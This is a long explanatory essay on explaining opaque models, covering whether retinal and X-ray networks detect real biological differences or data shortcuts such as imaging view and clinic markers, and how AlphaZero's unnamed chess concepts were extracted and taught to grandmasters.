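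Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, found that smokers on Kumejima had more masculine retinas by this index than non-smokers. The difference disappeared when they looked at men and women separately, because far more of the men smoked. Among women, those with hypertension or diabetes had slightly more feminine retinas. The group had expected the opposite, because they suspect that female hormones make a retina look feminine, and those hormones are thought to protect against both conditions.

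They then split the women at age 50, found the difference only in the older group, and proposed that high hormone levels had protected these women until menopause. They call this explanation hypothetical, and it may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result. When they analyzed sex, age, smoking and both diseases together, only sex was related to the index.

Data from children give the idea about hormones some support. The group's earlier formulas barely worked at age eight and a half (the paper gives both 56.3% and 63.2%), but reached 73.1% at eleven and a half and 80.4% in the adults of Kumejima. A feature that emerges around puberty would fit that pattern and would at least narrow down what to look for. On the gap between 80.4% and the 97% usually quoted for deep learning, Yamashita and colleagues write that their measurements may not fully capture how men's and women's retinas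 differ.

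## Is the unnoticed feature a fact about the world or a quirk of the data?

Even if somebody identified the feature that lets the best retinal networks beat measurements made by hand, the patient could still ask whether it has anything to do with being a woman. The feature might reflect a real difference between women's and men's eyes, or it might come from how a clinic took its photographs and whom it photographed. This question is easy to overlook because "the model used the width of the forks" and "wide forks are a sign of being female" sound like the same claim.

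Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, distinguish three things that scientists may want to know about a model. For the patient's photograph they would be:

1. Does the model predict well? Researchers check this by comparing its outputs with the recorded sex of new patients.
2. Does the model rely on the width of the forks? They check this by changing the forks and running the model again.
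3. Does the width of the forks reflect a person's sex? They can check this only by studying eyes.

Oh and Jin call these reliability, faithfulness and structure, and argue that reliability and faithfulness, however high, can't establish structure. Researchers compute reliability from the model's outputs and the right answers, and faithfulness from the model itself. Neither calculation includes anything about how eyes work, so a model that found a real difference and a model that found a coincidence could score the same on both.

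DeGrave and colleagues (2021) trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Heat maps highlighted the edges of the image and the small marker that shows which side is left. The maps were faithful to what the networks used, since swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output much more than swapping random patches of equal size. But the positive and negative X-rays came from different sources, so the networks could identify the source from the marker and predict the label from the source. Their performance fell by about half on images from new hospitals.

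A cue that goes with the disease everywhere is much harder to catch. Oh and Jin suggest the way staff position a patient's body. Suppose sick people are imaged lying down and healthy people standing in every hospital that anyone can test. A model that relies on posture will then make the same predictions as a model that detects the disease. Testing at another hospital can't tell the two models apart unless the link breaks there, in which case the cue was the easier kind to catch. One sick patient imaged in a healthy person's posture would distinguish them, but the ordinary data contain no such patient. Somebody has to add the disease to an image while keeping the posture fixed, or find a ward that images everybody in one position.

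Oh and Jin take the argument further by imagining a model that is right about every possible input and uses no spurious feature. Even this model might reach its answers by a different mechanism from nature's, so a faithful description of the model could still be wrong about how nature works. That seems right, but it matters less here, because "Women's vessels branch less" can be true and useful without any account of why. The main threat to a modest claim like this is a spurious cue such as posture.

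They do allow that a faithful explanation of a reliable model can suggest hypotheses, provided something outside the model supports them, such as an established theory or an experiment. Delavari and colleagues took much the same approach when they drew 14 hypotheses from their heat maps and tested them by measuring new eyes.

### Changing one thing in the picture

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, tried to show what a model responds to, and not just where, with a method called StylEx. It works in four steps:

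1. Train a classifier, for example one that predicts sex from retinal photographs. Theirs had an AUC of 0.94.
2. Train an image generator on the same photographs. It takes in a photograph and has to produce a copy that looks like the original and gets the same output from the classifier. The second requirement forces it to preserve details that matter to the classifier, even subtle ones.
3. Search the generator's internal settings, each of which tends to control one aspect of the picture. Turn each setting up and down, regenerate the picture and run the classifier again. Keep the settings that shift the output by more than 0.15 in the most images, and discard any that push it in inconsistent directions.
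4. Show a panel of experts pairs of pictures that differ in one setting. A clinical specialist describes what changed, and then the whole panel, which includes engineers and social scientists, discusses why the change might help the classifier.

This is a counterfactual test, so it gives direct evidence about what the classifier relies on. However, the generator may also alter details too fine to see, and the classifier might be responding to those. Lang and colleagues warn that the method may not consistently explain why a model gave a particular output for a particular image, which is what the patient wants to know. Explanations are also less interesting when the classifier performs poorly. The researchers aimed for AUCs above about 0.8, but the classifiers for smoking and high blood sugar scored only 0.71 and 0.70.

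The team applied StylEx to eight prediction tasks, using retinal photographs, photographs of the outside of the eye, and chest X-rays. The table gives some of the results.

| Change in the picture | Output that it raised | The panel's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Spokes of cloudiness in the lens | Cataract | Known sign |
| Narrower small arteries in the retina | High blood pressure | Known sign |
| Larger left side of the heart | Abnormal chest X-ray | Known sign |
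| Thicker, denser eyeliner | Low haemoglobin | Confounder |
| Paler edge of the eyelid | High blood sugar | Possible discovery |
| More visible vessels in the choroid | Male | Opposite of earlier research |

The known signs are reassuring because the method found them without any information about what doctors look for. But if a patient were told "the output rose because of your eyeliner", the explanation would be faithful to the model, yet it would tell them nothing about their blood. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and the eyeliner setting also pushed the predicted sex towards female, so the model may have been using eyeliner as a sign of sex.

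Other results fall between a fact about the body and a quirk of the data. Many older people have a pale ring at the edge of the cornea. Thickening this ring in the photographs lowered the model's predicted chance of high blood sugar, which surprised the panel because this measure of blood sugar tends to rise with age. The panel then looked at the source of the photographs, a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere. The older people who remain in it tend to be healthier. If the panel is right, the ring is a real sign of age, but its link with lower blood sugar comes from the programme's referral rule.

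The paler eyelid might reflect disease of the oil glands there, which is more common in people with diabetes. The panel proposed this as a hypothesis, alongside more ordinary explanations such as irritants and makeup, and did not recommend screening anyone on that basis.

Making the choroidal vessels more visible made the classifier more confident that the eye was a man's, while earlier research, according to Lang and colleagues, had suggested the opposite. The result fits Yamashita and colleagues' view that large vessels show through a thinner choroid in men, but that view conflicts with what Munk and colleagues wrote. The panel suspected that the data explained the result, because short-sightedness and pigment both affect how the back of the eye looks and might vary differently among the men and women in UK Biobank. There is decent evidence that this classifier relied on the visibility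 of the vessels, but whether men's choroidal vessels are more visible in general remains open.

For some settings (Lang and colleagues don't say how many), the experts could see the picture change but could not clearly describe the change or make sense of it. These cases resemble chick sexing before anyone drew the diagram. A reporter that showed the patient the two pictures would be more honest than one that picked the nearest anatomical term.

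### Race in X-rays

The most thorough attempt to explain away an unnoticed feature concerns race. Radiologists widely assumed that they could not tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to do it. They used the race that patients reported and treated race as a social, political and legal construct. On chest X-rays from three American collections, the AUC for identifying Black patients was between 0.94 and 0.99. When they trained a network on one collection and tested it on another, the AUC was between 0.96 and 0.98. Networks could also identify race from X-rays of the neck (0.92) and the hand (0.91), and less well from mammograms (0.81).

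The team then tested the explanations a doctor might offer. Where the table gives two figures, one comes from the MIMIC-CXR collection in Boston and the other from the CheXpert collection at Stanford.

| Proposed explanation | Test | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Predict race from body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Different diseases | Predict race from the diagnoses alone | 0.61 and 0.57 |
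| Different diseases | Use only X-rays with no abnormal finding | 0.94 |
| Denser bones | Clip the brightest pixels, where bone shows | 0.96 and 0.94 |
| Breast density and age | Predict race from these alone | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body size together | Predict race from all of them | 0.65 at best |
| One telltale region | Cover whatever the heat maps highlight | 0.67 or more |

The signal also did not seem confined to one level of detail. The researchers filtered out everything except fine detail, until their own radiologists could not tell that the picture was an X-ray, and the networks still performed well. Networks that saw only coarse structure also did well, up to a point. The AUC stayed above 0.95 when the images were shrunk to 160 pixels a side, and the networks did better than chance even on images of 4 by 4 pixels. In most cases, they did almost as well with a ninth of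 the picture as with the whole.

If someone asked why such a network gave its answer, we could truthfully say that the pattern it relies on is spread across the image and survives both kinds of filtering. A heat map would be a poor explanation. The highlighted areas did matter, since covering them lowered the AUC, but a reader would naturally assume that the rest of the image did not.

In their abstract, Gichoya and colleagues concluded that the detection of race was not due to proxies. Their results show only that none of the proxies the team could name explained it alone, and that one combination of them did not either. In the discussion, they are more careful and allow that a mixture of these and other features could be partly responsible.

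When they trained a network on data with equal rates of disease in each group, its AUC for race was 0.75, far below the usual 0.94 or more. A smaller training set could explain some of the drop, since balancing the groups usually means discarding images, but the results section doesn't discuss it.

### How hospitals take the pictures

Gichoya and colleagues also assumed that staff at the Boston and Stanford hospitals had imaged everybody the same way, "presumably independently of race". Lang and colleagues found reason to doubt this after training a similar network on the Boston data, which reached an AUC of 0.96. The height of the collarbones was one of the features that changed the network's output, and collarbones look higher when the beam passes from front to back (AP) rather than back to front (PA). Staff usually take AP images at the bedside of sicker patients.

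AP images made up 68.9% of the images of Black patients and 75.9% of those of White patients, according to Lang and colleagues' supplement. The panel had expected the opposite, because Black patients go into hospital more often, but the difference matches the direction the network had learned. So the collarbones probably carried information about how staff took the picture, and about race only through that.

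With those percentages, a classifier given only the view (AP or PA) would have an AUC of about 0.535 for telling Black patients from White ones. That is barely better than guessing, so the view alone cannot account for 0.96. But the view also correlates with exposure, posture and illness, and a network can combine many weak cues.

Lotter (2024) found that technical factors such as the view contribute a great deal to how well models detect race, as cited in Sutariya and Petersen's *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026). Lotter also reported that correcting for these factors reduced the models' tendency to miss disease in some groups.

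The choice of view can affect diagnosis too. In 112,104 chest X-rays, *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* (2026) found that the odds of consolidation, a sign of fluid or infection in the lung, were more than three times as high when the view was AP. A model that detects the view therefore also has a clue about the disease label.

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested whether the signal lies in the shades of grey rather than in anatomy. They counted how many pixels of each shade an image contains, which discards all shapes. According to Sutariya and Petersen, these counts alone were enough to identify race. Gichoya and colleagues had found that the average brightness of different tissues predicted race no better than chance (an AUC of 0.50), so the information must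 lie in the distribution of the shades and not just in the averages they tried. That distribution could reflect patients' bodies, the X-ray machines or both.

When networks identify race from heart scans, much of the signal seems to lie outside the heart. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025) reports that networks could identify race from magnetic resonance images with high accuracy. Accuracy stayed high when the researchers removed the heart from the images, but was lower when they cropped the images tightly around it. The heat maps highlighted fat under the skin and image artefacts. Since fat is part of the patient but artefacts are not, the origin of the signal remains unclear.

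Sutariya and Petersen tried to remove the race signal from a network that diagnoses disease. They cropped each chest X-ray to a box around the lungs, trained the network, froze it, and trained a second classifier to predict race from its activations. On images from another hospital, cropping reduced the AUC for race from 0.623 to 0.593 and hardly changed the diagnoses. On images from the original hospital, it did not reduce the AUC for race (0.639 before, 0.641 after). They present cropping as a success, though the effect looks small.

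Sutariya and Petersen's figures are much lower than Gichoya and colleagues' 0.97, partly because they measured how much information about race remained in a network trained to find disease. Gichoya and colleagues trained whole networks to find race.

### Present in the model, but hardly used

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) also used chest X-rays to test whether a model relies on what a probe can find in it. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, they studied foundation models, large networks whose activations other developers reuse for many tasks. They trained probes for 24 patient characteristics on 230,697 X-rays from Boston. They then subtracted from the activations whatever a linear formula could predict from one characteristic, and measured how much worse a simple classifier became at finding disease.

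| Characteristic | How well a probe could read it (AUC) | Loss in AUC for disease after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest characteristic to read but almost the least useful. Heart failure mattered most, though it was harder to read. The strength of a characteristic's association with the disease in these patients best predicted the loss. A model can therefore detect a patient's race without using it, and an honest reporter would have to say whether the model used race or only detected it.

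The method removes only information that a linear formula can capture. After the subtraction, a small neural network could still predict sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91. The researchers therefore repeated the removal with a nonlinear method for five of the characteristics. The ranking was the same, with sex and race at the bottom, though a little reliance on them remained.

The alternative is to edit the image. In *AI alignment in medical imaging*, Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026) used a generator to produce versions of an X-ray meant to differ only in the patient's race or sex, then tested whether the diagnosis changed. On synthetic benchmarks, this method flagged 96.1% of biased models, but also 22.0% of fair ones. It assumes that race is independent of everything else that shapes the image, including imaging conditions. The work on AP and PA views suggests that this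 is false in real hospitals. An edit meant to change only race may therefore also change the apparent view, and nobody would know which change altered the diagnosis.

Differences in how hospitals take images probably don't explain all the unequal results either. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared false alarms in 117 chest X-ray models. Within single hospitals, the false alarm rate differed significantly between racial groups in 114 of the models. When the comparison also held the X-ray view and the patient's age constant, 88 still showed a difference. Some of that drop may be due to the smaller groups being compared.

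### Beer and refried beans

A retina could plausibly differ between men and women, so a high AUC for predicting sex from retinal images is persuasive. Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling (2024) instead tested habits that no knee could show. They trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether a person avoided beer or refried beans, and the networks did surprisingly well, according to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*. The collection held more than 25,000 images, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, and the researchers ruled out chance.

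They attributed the results to shortcuts such as differences between X-ray machines and marks that identify the clinic. Diets vary by place, so a network that recognises the clinic can make a better guess about the beans. Some of the signal may also come from the knees themselves. Men and women differ in their bones and, on average, in how much they drink, so a network could use signs of sex in the knee to help predict beer drinking. In that case the feature would be a fact about the body, but "your knee shows that you drink beer" would still be false.

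Attempts to remove the shortcuts were only marginally successful. According to Hill, a network that could no longer use one cue would learn another that it had previously ignored, and the networks could even predict the year of an X-ray. This substitution makes it hard to find the real feature by eliminating the false ones. It also means that an explanation can go out of date when somebody retrains the model. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) cites another medical case, in which the identity of the scanner predicted hip fractures perfectly.

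Different networks have found the retinal signal in several countries, and people can measure part of it by hand. Both findings are evidence that the signal is real, and the knee study doesn't show otherwise. Good predictions on held-out images from the same collection are not evidence that it is real, because the networks that predicted beer drinking could also predict well on such images.

### Removing age and sex

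A shortcut is hardest to detect when it sits in the same place as the real sign. For example, glaucoma damages the optic disc, but ageing also changes it. *Mask of Truth* (2025) tested networks on images with parts masked out. It found no sign of a shortcut in glaucoma detection from performance alone, but warned that a model might focus on the correct region and use the wrong feature there.

Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, proposed a test for why a model gets worse when a feature is removed. Suppose that removing age from a glaucoma model's activations makes it worse. The model may have been treating old-looking eyes as diseased, a shortcut that would cause false alarms for healthy older people. Or glaucoma may make an eye look older, so that removing age also removed real signs of disease, which Sharma calls an overlap. The test compares sick and healthy people of the same age,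 because age then carries no information about who is sick. The age feature should still help the model in this comparison if it is an overlap, but not if it is a shortcut.

The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the images through a foundation model and record the activations. Subtract the average activation for people under 60 from the average for people of 60 and over, which gives a direction for age. Do the same for sex.
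2. Remove both directions from every activation, retrain a simple disease classifier, and record the change in its AUC, called Δ. A negative Δ means that the removal hurt.
3. Pair each diseased patient with a healthy one of the same sex whose age differs by at most two years. Repeat the removal using these pairs only, and call the result Δ_M.
4. Reassign the ages and sexes at random among the matched patients, and remove the meaningless directions that result. This shows how much it costs to remove any two directions.

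The excess cost E is the loss that remains after allowing for these random removals:

E = Δ_M − (1/K) · [Δ_M(π₁) + Δ_M(π₂) + … + Δ_M(π_K)]

Here each π is one random reassignment, and K is 20. An E near zero points to a shortcut, and a clearly negative E points to an overlap. In one test with an enlarged heart as the disease, removing age and sex lowered performance on matched patients by 0.023. Removing random directions lowered it by 0.024, so the excess was about zero and the drop isn't evidence of an overlap. Because a single set of pairs could give an unusual result by chance, Sharma repeated the matching 20 times and averaged the results.

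The largest initial drops in performance came from PAPILA, which has 87 eyes with glaucoma and 333 healthy ones. The healthy people in it are younger. Sharma could form only 79 age-matched pairs, too few to match on sex as well, so the matched figures control only for age.

| Foundation model | Δ, all eyes | Δ_M, matched on age | Average excess | Matchings with negative excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
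| RETFound (trained on retinas) | −0.057 | +0.010 | +0.017 | 1 of 20 |
| DINOv2 (trained on everyday images) | −0.090 | −0.003 | +0.003 | 8 of 20 |
| Dual-IFM (retinal, built to be interpretable) | −0.032 | +0.012 | +0.010 | 1 of 20 |

The effect disappeared in all three models, and Sharma concluded that they had used age as a shortcut. The classifiers could still detect glaucoma in the matched eyes, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.80, so they also used a signal other than age. Fine-tuning RETFound on PAPILA made the shortcut worse, although the AUC hardly changed. Among healthy eyes, the correlation between age and the glaucoma score rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50.

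The conclusion about PAPILA is plausible, but with only 79 pairs, there may still be an excess too small to detect. Sharma estimated from a larger retinal collection that the test can detect an excess as small as about 0.005. The smallest detectable excess is probably larger for PAPILA.

The test can also miss a real overlap. To check its sensitivity, Sharma altered the activations of diseased patients so that the disease looked like ageing. In retinal data, a large alteration led to a drop in performance of 0.125 across all patients but an excess of only −0.007, because the retrained classifier recovered much of the missing signal from related directions. The excess was easier to see in chest X-rays, at −0.024. A result near zero is therefore stronger evidence against a large overlap in the X-rays than in the retinal data.

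A more basic limit is that the test works only for attributes that someone can name and has recorded. In Sharma's results for the larger retinal collection, RETFound kept an excess of −0.008 after matching on age, and the excess was negative in 19 of 20 matchings. Someone who matched only on age would have reported an overlap with real biology. Matching on sex as well brought the excess to −0.0003. A third attribute, such as the camera or the clinic, could be behind other results, and Sharma notes that the matching doesn't control for either.

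An unnoticed feature has no label, so researchers can't compute its direction this way or match patients on it. They can still use the test to narrow down the explanations. If a retinal model predicts sex equally well after they match people on age, eye length and clinic, those three are no longer good explanations, but the researchers still don't know what the remaining signal is.

### Artefacts of the network

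A predictive feature could reflect a difference in people or an accident of how somebody collected the data. The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) described another possibility in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning*. Starting from results like Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with imperceptible features, he argued that some predictive features may be artefacts, which arise from the interaction between the input and the way a network processes it. He compared them to lens flare in a photograph. Light produces the bright rings as it passes through a working camera's lens. They aren't objects in the scene, but a person who understands how they form can use them to work out where the sun is.

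If some unnoticed features are like this, looking for them in the eye could be a mistake, like searching the landscape for the rings. Buckner argues that researchers need a theory of such artefacts before they can tell which features deserve scientific study.

One could argue that a feature is good enough if it predicts dependably, whatever its origin. Oh and Jin accept a view of this kind, Durán's reliabilism, for prediction, where a doctor may be justified in trusting an output without knowing why it is right. They reject it when somebody claims to have learned how the phenomenon itself works. The argument also assumes that the feature is dependable, but an artefact may be dependable only for one kind of network, just as a different lens produces a different flare.

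That suggests checking whether a very different system can use the same feature. Li and colleagues found that imperceptible features lose much of their usefulness under other training methods, which supports Buckner's suspicion. But the vessel branches that Delavari and colleagues counted can't be an artefact of the network, because a person can count them on a printed photograph. A difference in their number could still come from how a clinic chose its patients.

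## Can people learn ideas that only the machine had?

When Delavari and colleagues trained ophthalmologists to tell men's retinas from women's, they taught differences they had already found and named. Nobody can do that with an idea that exists only in a model's activations, so researchers have tried teaching such an idea through examples, without naming it, or inventing a new word for it.

The most ambitious attempt to teach by example used chess, where it is fairly easy to check whether people have grasped an idea, because they should start finding better moves. The model was DeepMind's AlphaZero, which started with only the rules and improved by playing against itself. Its training included no human games, so it could not have copied its ideas from people.

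### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For any position, the network computes a probability for each move and an expected result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The search works roughly like this:

1. Start from the current position and follow a move that the network rates as promising, then a promising reply, and so on until the line reaches a position that the search has not yet examined.
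2. Run the network on that position to get its expected result.
3. Use this number to update the estimates for all the moves that led there.
4. Repeat many times, then play the move that the search favours. It may not be the move that the network rated highest at first.

During training, the network learns to predict the search's conclusions and the results of the games. Conclusions that took a long search to reach early in training can therefore become part of the network's first guess later.

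In one position, White's queen and rooks are lined up against a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing there with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. If a spectator asks why, the usual answer is a line of best play, the sequence of moves AlphaZero predicts for both sides. This answer is faithful, because the search did compare such lines, and it would also be complete if the line ended in checkmate. But most lines stop at a position where the expected result is, say, 0.3, a number the network computed from its activations. The spectator still doesn't know what was good about the move, because the line doesn't explain why the final position has that expected result.

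This example comes from *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), which makes the same distinction. The mathematical reason for a line is that each of its moves has the highest estimated value, but many different ideas could explain why those values are high.

### Familiar ideas in the network

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) began with concepts that chess players would recognise, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They wrote 116 such concepts as small computer functions and added the components that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, uses to score a position. They then trained linear probes on positions from 100,000 human games to predict each concept from AlphaZero's activations at each layer.

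Many of the concepts could be predicted well, although AlphaZero had learned chess on its own. Even the relative values of the pieces, estimated from the network's expected results, settled near those that beginners learn. A spectator might therefore hope that the queen's retreat can be explained in ordinary chess language.

A probe can find only concepts that researchers have already listed. For most concepts, the probes' accuracy rose over roughly the first ten of the network's 20 blocks of layers, then levelled off or fell. McGrath and colleagues inferred that the later blocks either select the move or compute features outside their list. When they used an unsupervised method, most of the patterns it found in the later layers remained unexplained.

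A familiar name can also fit a feature imperfectly. One probe estimated Stockfish's overall score from AlphaZero's activations. Its most extreme errors included 12 positions where the estimate was too favourable to White, and in all 12, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. McGrath and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero's network has to account for such a capture in advance, whereas Stockfish leaves it to a separate search. Saying that the network scores positions as Stockfish does would be mostly true, but it would mislead a listener about positions like these.

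The network's choice of moves can also vary from one training run to the next. McGrath and colleagues compared four runs on a position from the Ruy Lopez, a popular opening in which many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. Two networks gave one reply probabilities of 89% and 93%, while the other two gave the other reply 86% and 89%. A pattern found in a single network could therefore be specific to that network rather than an insight into chess, much like the artefacts that worried Buckner.

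In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues probed a different kind of chess network, one that plays without any search, for six familiar concepts such as control of the centre. The probes were up to 85% accurate in early layers but only 50 to 65% accurate in deep ones. What happens in the deep layers may be "alien", as they describe it, or the network may have finished using a concept by then and no longer keep it in a form that a probe can read.

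### Directions that nobody labelled

Schut and colleagues wanted to find the ideas that were missing from such lists. They used the fact that AlphaZero's search produces both a line that it prefers and others that it rejects. Suppose that the preferred line is good because it builds something up, such as the activity of White's pieces. There may then be a direction in activation space along which the preferred line scores higher after every move. The researchers looked for the simplest vector v that fits:

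minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t ≤ T

z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after t moves of the preferred line, z⁻ₜ is the same for a rejected line, and T is the length of the line. v·z is the sum of the products of matching entries in v and z. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and keeping it small tends to set most entries to zero. If the preferred line is good because it avoids something, the inequality is reversed. The problem is convex, so any solution that no small change can improve is the best overall, and a computer can find it reliably.

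A small example uses a three-number layer, a preferred line, and two rejected lines. Line A differs from the preferred line from the start, while line B shares the preferred line's first move. The constraint as written would also allow v to be all zeros, so the example requires the preferred line to score at least 1 higher.

| Position | Number 1 | Number 2 | Number 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred line, after move 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
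| Line A, after move 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Preferred line, after move 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Line A, after move 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Line B, after move 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

With line A as the only rejected line, the smallest solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0). The preferred line scores 1.5 and then 2, and line A scores 0.5 and then 1. But this vector gives line B a score of 2 after move 2, the same as the preferred line. For the preferred line to beat both rejected lines, v has to become (0.5, 0.5, 0). The preferred line then scores 2 after move 1 and 3 after move 2, line A scores 1 and 2, and line B scores 2 after move 2. This is why Schut and colleagues included rejected lines that branch off at later moves. The extra comparisons rule out vectors that fit by accident and make it less likely that one vector mixes several ideas.

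One of the layers they studied has 16,384 numbers instead of three. With so many numbers, a computer could probably find a vector for almost any line, including a meaningless one. Like a successful probe, a vector that fits many positions does not show that AlphaZero's preference depends on it. Schut and colleagues list the difficulty of establishing causal links among the limitations of concept-based methods.

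### Could another network learn it?

The researchers therefore needed a way to discard useless vectors. They required that a concept be teachable, first to another network:

1. Find positions in which the same vector separates the preferred line from a rejected one. Schut and colleagues call these prototypes.
2. Choose a student, which is an earlier version of AlphaZero saved during training. It has to be the latest version that picks the same move as the finished AlphaZero in fewer than 20% of the prototypes, so that it knows chess but probably not the concept.
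3. Train the student to match AlphaZero's move probabilities on some of the prototypes.
4. Test it on prototypes that it has not seen. Compare it with a student that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. In the examples Schut and colleagues report, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought the student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play to reach. Students trained on random positions improved much less.

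This is good evidence that the prototypes have something learnable in common, but weaker evidence that the students learned one particular idea. Students that trained on prototypes also did better on random positions, so the prototypes may be more instructive in general than the average position.

Schut and colleagues then tried to keep only concepts that were new to people. They took 17,184 positions each from AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games, ran them through the network, and counted how many independent directions the activations spanned. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and the grandmasters' games 7,857. The board positions spanned almost the same number of directions in both sets (728 for AlphaZero and 730 for the grandmasters), so more varied positions do not explain the gap.

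For each concept vector v, they then measured how well it could be rebuilt from each set of directions:

novelty = min over β of ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min over γ of ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²

The h's are directions from human games, the a's are directions from AlphaZero's games, and the β's and γ's are the weights that give the closest match. If the best match from human games leaves an error of 0.30 and the best match from AlphaZero's leaves 0.22, the novelty is 0.08. A concept passed only if its novelty was positive for every number of directions the researchers tried. This test removed 27.1% of the concepts that had survived the first filter. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 survived the first filter and 17 or 18 survived both.

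The novelty filter looks like the weakest part of the method. The vectors came from AlphaZero's games, so it is not very surprising that those games reconstruct them better than human games do. A positive score would be easier to interpret alongside the score of a well-known idea extracted from the same games in the same way. An idea could also pass the filter because people understand it but seldom play it. Schut and colleagues concede that a new concept may be closely related to known ones, but argue that it can still be new in the kind of position where AlphaZero applies it.

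### Four grandmasters

Four people then tried to learn the surviving concepts. All were among the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players, and each had won a world championship (classical, blitz or women's).

Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero chose. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last stages at random, so neither stage should have been systematically easier. The concepts had no names, and nobody told the players which puzzles belonged together.

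One puzzle shows the difficulty the grandmasters faced. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, provoking Black into pushing a pawn one square to drive it away, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The two versions differ only in the position of that pawn. Several moves later, White gives up the queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. According to Schut and colleagues, White is better if the pawn has moved and losing if it has not.

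The table shows how many puzzles each grandmaster solved, with AlphaZero's choice counting as the right answer. The last row gives the total for all four players.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0% → 42% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 33% → 58% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 25% → 42% |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 38% → 47% |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 25% → 47% |

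(The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, which would fit 7 of 16 rather than 7 of 15.)

All four players improved. If each had been equally likely to get better or worse, that would happen one time in 16, so luck is possible but not the most natural explanation. Schut and colleagues also report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error seems too small. They write that the players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The changes must be whole numbers of puzzles, and no set of whole numbers that matches both these counts and the average gain has a standard error below about 0.3. The gain would then be less than three standard errors above zero, and even this treats the concepts as independent, although each player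 contributed several of them.

The lack of a control group is a more serious problem. Between the two tests, the players studied a dozen or more solutions in which a superhuman program made surprising moves, so they may have just learned to distrust the natural move rather than learned the concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that players at this level are harder to influence in this way because they routinely look for non-obvious ideas. Their argument is reasonable, but training the student networks on prototypes also helped them with unrelated positions, which gives some grounds for doubt.

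The study could have used the same four players as a control group, since four more world champions would be hard to recruit. Each player could have taken both tests on some concepts without seeing any of AlphaZero's solutions for them. If players improved equally on the concepts they had studied and those they hadn't, the improvement would be general. This would have taken more of the grandmasters' time, which was already limited. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and want a larger one, which seems right. Their results show that very strong players can get better at predicting AlphaZero's moves after studying them, and make it plausible that the players learned specific ideas.

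A doctor could also show the patient who asked about "female, 93%" retinal photographs in which the model's pattern is strong, next to others in which it is weak. But the photographs will differ in other ways too, and the patient may pick up on the wrong difference, as the doctor did with the heat map. Chess players can check their guess on a new puzzle, and the patient would need to check theirs on new photographs before anyone could say that the examples had explained the prediction.

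### What the players said about the ideas

The grandmasters also wrote down their thoughts on the puzzles. They called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "very nice", but also "not natural". One wrote that a quiet queen move AlphaZero had chosen stopped a black knight from reaching a good square and protected one of White's important squares, and that the queen would be better placed if White later advanced a certain pawn.

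This comment makes claims about the board, about AlphaZero and possibly about the player's own thinking, and each needs different evidence. The claims about the board are easy to check, and a strong player will usually get them right. But they can be right even if AlphaZero preferred the move for other reasons. The player was discussing a line that AlphaZero had supplied, so the comment explains another player's decision after the fact. The explanation may be correct, but nobody tested it. A tester could alter the position so that the knight can't reach its good square whether or not the queen moves, and see whether AlphaZero still makes the same queen move.

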